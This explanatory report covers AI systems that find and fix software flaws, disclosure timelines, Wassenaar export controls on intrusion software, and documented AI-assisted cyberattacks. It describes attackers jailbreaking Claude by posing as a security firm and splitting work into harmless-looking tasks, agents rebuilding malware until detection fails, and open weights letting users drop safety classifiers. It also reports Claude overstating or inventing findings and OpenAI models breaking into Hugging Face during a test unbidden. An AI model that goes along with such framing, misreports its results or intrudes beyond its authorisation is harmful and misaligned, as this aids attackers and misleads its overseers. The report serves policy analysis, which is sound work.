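# Balancing innovation and safeguards in regulating AI systems that find and fix security flaws

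## How AI finds and fixes security flaws, and why that is hard to regulate

AI systems that find and fix security flaws are built around a large language model, which is trained on text and computer code. Such a system reads a program's source code, looks for mistakes an intruder could exploit, runs the program to check that the mistakes are real, and writes the fixes. Since about 2025, the best of these systems have done all this with little or no human direction. Finding and confirming flaws is also useful to intruders, so governments and AI companies now have to decide who may build and use these systems, and on what conditions.

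### One flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a serious one in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of all websites by one estimate. An attacker could use the flaw to run code remotely on a site, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

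The flaws were zero-days until the finders reported them, meaning that PHP's maintainers did not know of them and no repair existed. The finders followed coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainers privately and publishing only after an agreed time. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the maintainers spent two months preparing a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections.

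The secrecy had already failed when the patch came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploit attempts to 17 October. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain some effect, such as control of a machine. Many sites went offline as a precaution. Arghire also reports mass activity soon after the patch's release, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that the activity fell short of mass attacks.

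A patch protects only those who install it, and some could not. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which follows the repair across the internet, lists fixed releases for four branches of PHP but no official fix for version 8.1 or older. The announcement therefore left sites on those older versions worse off, unless their owners upgraded or someone else adapted the fix.

People who find a security flaw usually give the product's maker 90 days to fix it. If there is no patch by then, Google's Project Zero team publishes the flaw anyway. If the patch arrives in time, the team withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install it (Willis, 2025). The deadline is meant to make makers fix flaws faster, since they used to take much longer, and it seems to have worked. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that makers had fixed 96.9% of flaws in time and that it had published only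 60 without a patch.

The arrangement depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, no longer assumes this because different models increasingly find the same bugs. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will still negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

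AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) may need only a hint about a flaw to find a way to exploit it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a programmer who gave his agents only a rough idea of what a flaw was about. They found the exploit, and he could have been using it well before the public patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) concludes from his account that patching and release need to be faster. His account covers one person's trial on one flaw, but the early attacks on PHP are at least consistent with it.

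### What an autonomous system does, step by step

The best-documented systems of this kind come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the seven finalists' code and the organisers' records. The organisers planted one of the contest's errors, for example, in Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, in a long function that reads JSON data. The function had five places where it could run past the end of a block of memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

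A system first maps which functions in the code call which others and where outside data enters. The contest made this easier than it is elsewhere by supplying harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software.

The system then looks for possible flaws. The older technique, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them crash it. In the newer one, a language model reads the code with help from conventional analysis tools and lists likely flaws, which the system then filters. Most finalists used both techniques and passed results between them. A model's failed attempt to trigger a flaw was often a good starting point for the fuzzer.

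To confirm a suspected flaw, the system has to make the program misbehave. It constructs an input that should trigger the error and runs the program on it with a sanitizer, a tool that reports exactly where the program misused memory. For Shadowsocks, that input is a piece of JSON that triggers the error in the function. The contest called such an input a "proof of vulnerability".

The next step is to judge how severe the flaw is, since a crash in a rarely used image viewer matters less than a way into a web server. The contest tested the related skill of sorting true alerts from false ones, but did not score judgments of severity. The top scorer at sorting alerts got 10 of 13 right.

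To write a patch, the system traces the crash back to its cause and has a model propose a change. In Shadowsocks, the right change is to check the length of the data. Some of the finalists' systems found the same pattern in all five places and repaired them together, including places where they had no input that triggered the flaw.

To test the patch, the system rebuilds the program, replays the input that crashed it and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the system tries again. Two finalists also briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for ways around the patch.

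Automated tests accepted many incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two simpler patching tools, both running on a model from February 2025, and had people review every patch that passed the automated checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping the number of times a loop could run. One repair to Shadowsocks stopped the overflow but made part of the encoding code unreachable. The top two finalists did better, with about four in five patches correct, but two others got fewer than one in three right. Anyone who wants the law to require AI-written patches has to account for the fact that a wrong patch can pass every automated test and leave the flaw in place.

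### The 2025 final as a baseline

In the August 2025 final, the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges drawn from real open-source projects, 54 million lines of code in all. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that no model could have memorised the answers in training. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, with fewer points for late submissions and a penalty for careless ones.

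DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Many accounts still use the announcement-day figures of 77% and 61%, which were based on a count of 70 planted flaws that the organisers later corrected to 63. DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of the 54 found.

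These totals combine the results of all seven finalists, and no single system did as well as the percentages may suggest. The team that came fourth reports that its project, FuzzingBrain, found 28 flaws in the final. Six were zero-days, so at most 22 were planted flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which the teams had patched.

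The widely quoted cost of $152 per task is for any successful submission, whether a patch or a verdict on an alert, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides of Carney, the DARPA official who ran the contest. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. That includes work duplicated across the seven teams, and it is still cheap by the standards of security consulting.

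Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, could find 34 of the 63 flaws under good conditions. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer could not, mostly where an input had to follow a complicated format or get past a logical condition. They also missed some easy flaws because their systems had crashed. So the results are a lower bound on what AI can do, since the finalists used mid-2025 models inside somewhat fragile software. By 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

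All seven teams published their systems as open source, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside the original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After moving the winning system to a framework that runs locally, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The finalists also continued their work, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

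### Where defence and attack part

Defenders and attackers do the same work until they confirm a flaw. They map the code, pick out suspicious sections and look for an input that triggers the error. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker develops the crash into a useful exploit, such as one that gives access to the machine. In DARPA's previous contest of this kind, which ended in 2016, systems wrote exploits against their opponents as well as patches. The 2025 final rewarded only finding and fixing flaws, but the ability to find them would be just as useful to an attacker.

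Defensive and offensive work overlap even in the later steps. Zorz describes OpenAI's plan for handling critical flaws, which the company drew up after PHP. Under the plan, responders use frontier models to look for ways around a new patch, and some defenders receive working exploits if their jobs require them. Attackers can learn from patches, because a change to public code shows where the flaw was.

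This is why a request does not reveal its purpose. Suppose someone pastes in the Shadowsocks function and asks for memory errors, with an input to demonstrate each. A maintainer, a student, a company that relies on the tool, and someone planning to break into the computers that run it could all send the request in the same words. The code is public, so having it proves nothing about the sender. These people differ in whether they have permission to test the target and in what they do with the answer, and neither is in the text. Ghanem (2026) observes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the same family of models increasingly writes software, defends it and attacks it, which rules out banning only the attacking kind.

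A developer can still screen requests as long as it controls the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. If the weights stay on its servers, the developer can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Users sometimes get past such safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that may work for one narrow request or for a whole class of them. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a user can leave the classifier out. The contest's finalists published the software around their models, but nearly all of them relied on commercial models whose weights stayed private.

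### Where a rule can apply

Lawmakers and companies have six main places to intervene.

| Point | What a rule can require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Leaving attack material out of the data, or limits on training cyber-capable models (those near the level of skilled specialists) | Skill at repairing code is also skill at finding its flaws |
| Testing | Measurement of a model's cyber abilities before release | A test can miss an ability, and it takes time |
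| Release | Delay, approval or a ban | Developers in other countries may release anyway |
| Choice of users | Checks on identity and purpose, with fuller access for vetted defenders | Small projects and foreign defenders may fail the checks or never apply |
| Security of the weights | Protection against theft by outsiders and staff | Irrelevant once weights are public |
| Duties to patch | Deadlines for makers to repair and for operators to install | Maintainers may lack the staff, and old software may have no one to repair it |

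The first five slow the spread of the ability, but each can also slow defenders. If a classifier blocks a maintainer's request, the flaw remains. A hospital that waits months for a government to approve a model keeps running its old software in the meantime. But releasing a model to everyone as soon as it is finished also gives it to attackers, who need only one unpatched machine.

Patching duties, by contrast, take nothing away from defenders, and the evidence since the contest suggests that much of the delay is in patching. Of 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain's team later found in open-source projects, maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36 when the team reported its results. Theori, which placed third in the final, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations. Some others declined help because they thought their own security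 staff were sufficient, while others wanted it but could not get the necessary permissions. Wider access to better models would not by itself remove these obstacles.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the general problem an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The PHP flaws posed a small version of this dilemma. A 30-day deadline would have expired in September, before a patch was released. The maintainers instead took two months, which was long enough for someone to attack first.

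## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Governments were using export controls to restrict tools for breaking into computers long before AI could build them. These controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or information abroad. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate such controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The negotiators wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also covered much of the work of finding and fixing security flaws. The US version took effect only in March 2022.

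### Why governments wanted controls

Demand for the controls came out of the Arab Spring. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes how the uprisings exposed repressive governments' use of Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Campaigners in Britain pressed their government to restrict sales of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam data. Human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying Libya with equipment that activists said had enabled torture. According to the trade newsletter WTTL (2013), European states proposed the new controls after discovering their own firms' sales to Muammar Gadhafi's government.

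The best-known products were Hacking Team's Remote Control System and Gamma International's FinFisher. Police can use such tools lawfully, but Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* cites reports that Ethiopia's government used European ones to spy on people living in the US and the UK.

Britain and France negotiated two additions to the lists. One covered systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole city or country, and later drew relatively few objections. The other covered intrusion software. The British had proposed controlling "offensive cyber tools", by which they meant malware that governments use to take over a device, according to Omanovic (2013) in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*.

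### What the wording covered

The Arrangement's definition of intrusion software covered programs that someone had built or adapted to hide from monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to get past a computer's other defences. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Many working exploits fit that definition. For example, modern systems shuffle the layout of memory so that an intruder cannot predict where anything is. An exploit often has to get past this defence before it can run its own instructions. An input that only crashes a program, which was enough to score in DARPA's contest, probably does not fit the definition.

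According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015), the controls applied to systems and programs built to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to "technology", meaning technical information, for developing such software. They did not cover intrusion software itself. If they had, a spyware victim who crossed a border with an infected phone would have been exporting a controlled item.

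The export control's wording fit a vendor like Hacking Team, which sold customers the tools to plant and control spyware. But companies also hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, and the testers' software generates and delivers exploits too. The wording applied whether or not the target's owner had agreed to the attack.

Vulnerability research fell under the control on technology. A researcher who explains how to exploit a flaw is sharing information for developing intrusion software, and sending that explanation to another country is an export. The lists exempted both publicly available technology and basic scientific research, according to cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). But coordinated disclosure, the most careful way to report a flaw, fell outside the exemption for public information because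 it requires keeping the report private until there is a patch.

### The US proposal of 2015

Wassenaar decisions have no legal force until members write them into their own law. The EU put intrusion software on its control list in 2015. In the US, the task fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada.

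The proposal expressly included penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It removed almost all the usual exceptions, including one for mass-market software. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for anything that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. It would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to certain contractual partners, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The bureau expected to issue broad licences to make up for the lost exceptions. It admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

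The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that the US eventually adopted, groups them into three main complaints: that the controls described the wrong things, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and could cripple research.

Google (2015) expected to need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss vulnerabilities across borders. The rule could have covered their emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations in person. At the bureau's estimate of 58 minutes per application, 10,000 applications would have taken about 9,700 hours, not counting the wait for decisions. Google argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug so that it can be fixed.

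The bureau tried to calm researchers by publishing answers to common questions, which the forum thread *Wassenaar Arrangement FAQ published* quotes. The bureau said that exploit code would not need a licence, but technical data for developing exploits might. One participant in the thread could not see the difference and was "pretty sure exploit samples are technical data". The objection is fair, because a proof-of-concept exploit is a program that also shows people how to write exploits. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the proposal was still too broad and ambiguous despite its answers.

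Critics disagreed about whether the fault lay in the international text or the American version of it. The digital rights group EFF (2015) blamed the American drafting and pointed out that Britain's version of the same controls did not affect vulnerability reporting. Privacy International supported export controls, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) conceded that the US proposal lacked clear protection for research into exploits, which it maintained the controls were never meant to restrict. According to Hinck, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the Wassenaar definition itself was too broad.

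The comments were forecasts that nobody could check, because the proposal never took effect. They still persuaded the US government to withdraw it. The government concluded that a better domestic rule would not be enough, so it went back to Wassenaar to seek changes to the text.

### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

Changing the text was slow because Wassenaar works by consensus. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the US would try to remove the intrusion software controls. That December the other members would not even accept narrower wording, according to Hinck. The US tried again in 2017, with outside security experts such as Katie Moussouris advising its delegation, and the members agreed to three main changes.

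They replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which describes more closely what a spyware operator does to infected machines. They also exempted software that only delivers updates a system's owner has authorised, and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it.

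The US took almost four more years to write these changes into its own rules. Its rule of October 2021 came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE does not cover:

- embargoed countries;
- government users in a long list of other countries, with some exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan;
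- private users in a shorter list that includes China and Russia, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or the user is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or a US subsidiary.

The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. The 2013 wording did not take the owner's consent into account.

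The bureau received only 12 comments. One company warned that requiring exporters to check whether foreign researchers were acting for a government before talking to them would discourage collaboration. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2022), the bureau agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement. It also closed a loophole that would have let exporters add encryption to a hacking tool and then use the separate exception for encryption products.

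The bureau estimated that the rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That figure covers the time companies spend filling in forms, at $30 an hour, but not the time they spend working out whether they need a licence, which is probably the larger cost for a rule this complicated. A commenter called the estimate far too low but offered no other figure.

How the rule applies to AI is less clear. It covers software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model that can also write exploits does not obviously qualify, but a product built on one for that purpose might. Published software is outside the US export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). A company might therefore need a licence to sell an exploit generator to one foreign customer but not to post the same program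 publicly online. In June 2026 the Commerce Department again used export controls, this time to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

### One bug report under each version

Suppose a researcher in the US finds a zero-day in a router made by a German company. She privately sends the company a working exploit as proof, along with a write-up of how she developed it.

| Version | The exploit | The write-up |
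|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar text, 2013 | Not controlled | Controlled, unless it counts as public information or basic scientific research |
| US proposal, 2015 (never in force) | No licence | No licence if she sends it on the understanding that it will become public; otherwise a licence |
| Wassenaar text, 2017 | Not controlled | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| US rule, 2021 (in force from March 2022) | No licence | No licence, even if nobody ever publishes it |

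Before 2022, she could have sent the report without a licence under these controls, because the US had not put the 2013 text into its own law. Under the 2015 proposal, if the German company wanted to keep the details secret, as some do, she would have had to apply for a licence while the routers stayed vulnerable. The favourable treatment for foreign partners would probably not have helped her, since it required a contract with a US company. The policy of refusing licences for zero-day capabilities might also have applied to a write-up of a zero-day.

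Under the present rule, she could send the same report to a manufacturer in China. The disclosure exemption covers the report regardless of who receives it, although sanctions and other export rules may still apply. She could also send the software that generated the exploit under ACE, as long as the manufacturer was private and needed the software to fix the flaw. She would need a licence to send the software to a Chinese government agency.

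The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would not cover sending the unpublished write-up to a fellow researcher in China who had no part in the repair, so she would probably need a licence. In 2021, commenters asked the bureau to exempt routine sharing of this kind. It declined, saying that much of what they described, such as information about attackers' techniques, was already outside the control.

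### Whether the controls reduced abuse

There is little evidence that the controls reduced sales of surveillance tools to repressive governments. Hinck reports that European companies were still being found to have sold such tools to Middle Eastern dictators after the EU adopted the controls, and that the EU then set about revising its export law to protect human rights. The controls may still have prevented other sales, because some governments may have refused licences and some vendors may never have applied.

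A 2015 leak of Hacking Team's files showed more of how vendors behaved. Many had learned to work within the export system, getting licences when they could and otherwise doing business in secret, according to Gadgets Tech Gadgets' *Google says controversial export proposal would make the world 'less secure'* (2017). A licensing system can stop an abusive sale only if the vendor applies and the government refuses. That government may also want its surveillance companies to succeed, or may use the same products itself.

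Vendors can also sell from countries with looser rules. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law automatically adopts the Arrangement's controls. In early 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it substantially reduced its licence requirements.

*Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) quotes the department's hope that the US rule will ensure US companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". The bureau expected only 170 extra applications a year and did not estimate how many abusive sales the rule would prevent. So few applications would mean little extra work for defenders, but officials would also have few sales to refuse.

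## Attackers use AI agents: the 2025 espionage campaign and later cases

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Security researchers disputed how much of this was new. Many more cases followed in 2026, and people have cited them as evidence for three claims: that AI lets unskilled people attack, that it makes skilled attackers faster, and that it carries out attacks without people. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger than for the other two.

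### The campaign against 30 organisations

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code to split each attack into small tasks, pass them to several copies of Claude and track the results. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the framework relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that penetration testers already use.

People chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude's training should have made it refuse to help, so they claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless alone.

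Claude then surveyed the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested exploits. It reported its findings, and a human operator decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operator approved what to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

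Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which people did. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part.

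Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its detection systems. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement first said thousands per second, but the company corrected this the next day. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. By then, the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

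### What security researchers doubted

Most of the criticism was about evidence. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Everyone else had to take the account on trust. Anthropic published indicators for several groups in its next big report on misuse, in September 2026.

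Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary but found this more worrying, since other groups could easily get them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. The report does not answer her question, and the closest thing to an answer is Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people.

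Others doubted the autonomy figure. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the whole thing "a marketing stunt". Anthropic has a commercial interest, and its report recommends AI for defence. But Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, and Anthropic's diagram shows people checking Claude's work at four or more points. Part of the disagreement is about what the percentage measures, because a person who picks the target and approves the break-in controls the attack even while doing little of the work.

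The link to China rests on several kinds of evidence, some of it unpublished. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the fact that the attackers worked office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own and avoid being watched. Saade suggested that they may have wanted the US government to notice. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, later attributed the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus".

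### Attackers with little skill

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to help compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's threat intelligence team rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*. The attacker exploited weak security settings rather than advanced vulnerabilities, and AI made it possible to attack many of these easy targets.

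Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one example, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site for looking up individuals linked to a political movement.

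This would once have taken a team, but it is unclear how skilled the activist was. They built a custom scanner to find exposed access keys and used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. Another group in the report included two Chinese undergraduates who also had relevant training, as both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

Attackers who use AI can also fail for lack of skill. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely against a popular administration tool, but their mistakes probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google reported the flaw to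 the tool's maker, which patched it.

The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 provide a broader sample. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that orchestration, the ability to set up AI to carry out many steps of an attack, separated high-risk accounts from low-risk ones more than technical skill did. Orchestration also takes skill, but free frameworks now provide much of the setup that the 2025 group had to build.

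So AI has extended what people with some skill can do, and may be starting to help those with less. None of these cases clearly shows a novice getting into a well-defended organisation. Novices may not need to, since many water utilities, hospitals and local governments are poorly defended. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects these organisations to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

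### Skilled attackers working faster

The clearest example is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, modified and rebuilt the malware until it got through. New detections used to slow attackers down because they had to rewrite their tools by hand, but this group can now rewrite its tools with much less effort.

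Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

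AI is also speeding up the search for new flaws. The group that included the Chinese students had Claude examine the software of network appliances around the clock, form theories about vulnerabilities, and test exploits on copies in a lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group kept the results to itself, but its method was essentially the same as that of the finalists in DARPA's contest.

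These are Anthropic's figures about its own users, and it chose the cases because they were notable. The figures would be more informative if compared with how long similar attacks take without AI. Still, the evidence is much stronger than it was with the 2025 campaign alone, because the cases involve several unrelated groups and Anthropic's evidence now includes details that outsiders can check.

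### Attacks without people

Whether AI attacks without people depends on the part of the attack. Some of the 2026 operations ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, and the Russian group had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access without anyone involved. Some attackers have also automated the checks that Claude's errors made necessary. One criminal group's system retested each finding to see whether it gave access before adding it to a report.

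But people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful, since people directed every step of several of the worst intrusions in its report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without any attacker ordering the intrusion.

### The Binance theft

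Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that authorities and companies froze about $3 billion of it within days. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

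According to Binance's own investigation, AI played a smaller part. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters and got another engineer to download an interview assignment that contained malicious code. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the theft on employees having AI write their code, but in Binance's account the coding tool was only used to lure the first employee into the malicious download.

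AI played a more direct part on 20 October, when the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thought this was the only new thing about the attack. The rest was a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

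The thieves also moved the money unusually fast, through about 12,000 wallets. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, thought they had probably used ordinary automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent.

The public evidence favours Segal. The attackers destroyed some of their tools and traces, so they may have used AI in ways that nobody has found. But TraderTraitor had already stolen $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so it already knew how to carry out such a theft. Much of the alarm was about future attacks. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicts that AI will soon "turbocharge" such thefts. It may, but this theft provides little evidence either way.

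### How people used the cases in policy arguments

Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that it should keep releasing models despite the risk of such misuse, because defenders need the same abilities. It also called for better safeguards and more sharing of information about threats.

Meserole made a similar case to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. He cited misuse by state-linked hackers and unsophisticated criminals, and argued for AI-assisted defence, better security standards and clearer legal guidance on what companies may tell each other. He declined to advocate specific policies. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of his recommendations would stop them from releasing a model.

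On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). In *Intel agencies*, CyberScoop took this to mean that the public would soon have access to advanced hacking models, although the statement does not mention public access. The agencies told business leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and prepare for breaches. They did not ask for new laws or cite any cases or classified evidence.

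Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, used the warning to argue for wider access. He said China was months or even weeks from matching American AI, so federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators needed advanced US models to find their own vulnerabilities first.

The cases only weakly support restricting the most powerful models. All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, or attackers may not have needed those models. Identity checks would not have stopped the French-speaking activist, who spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, because the checks would have approved those customers. At Binance, the AI tool belonged to the victim, so the relevant safeguard would have been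 a limit on what the tool could access.

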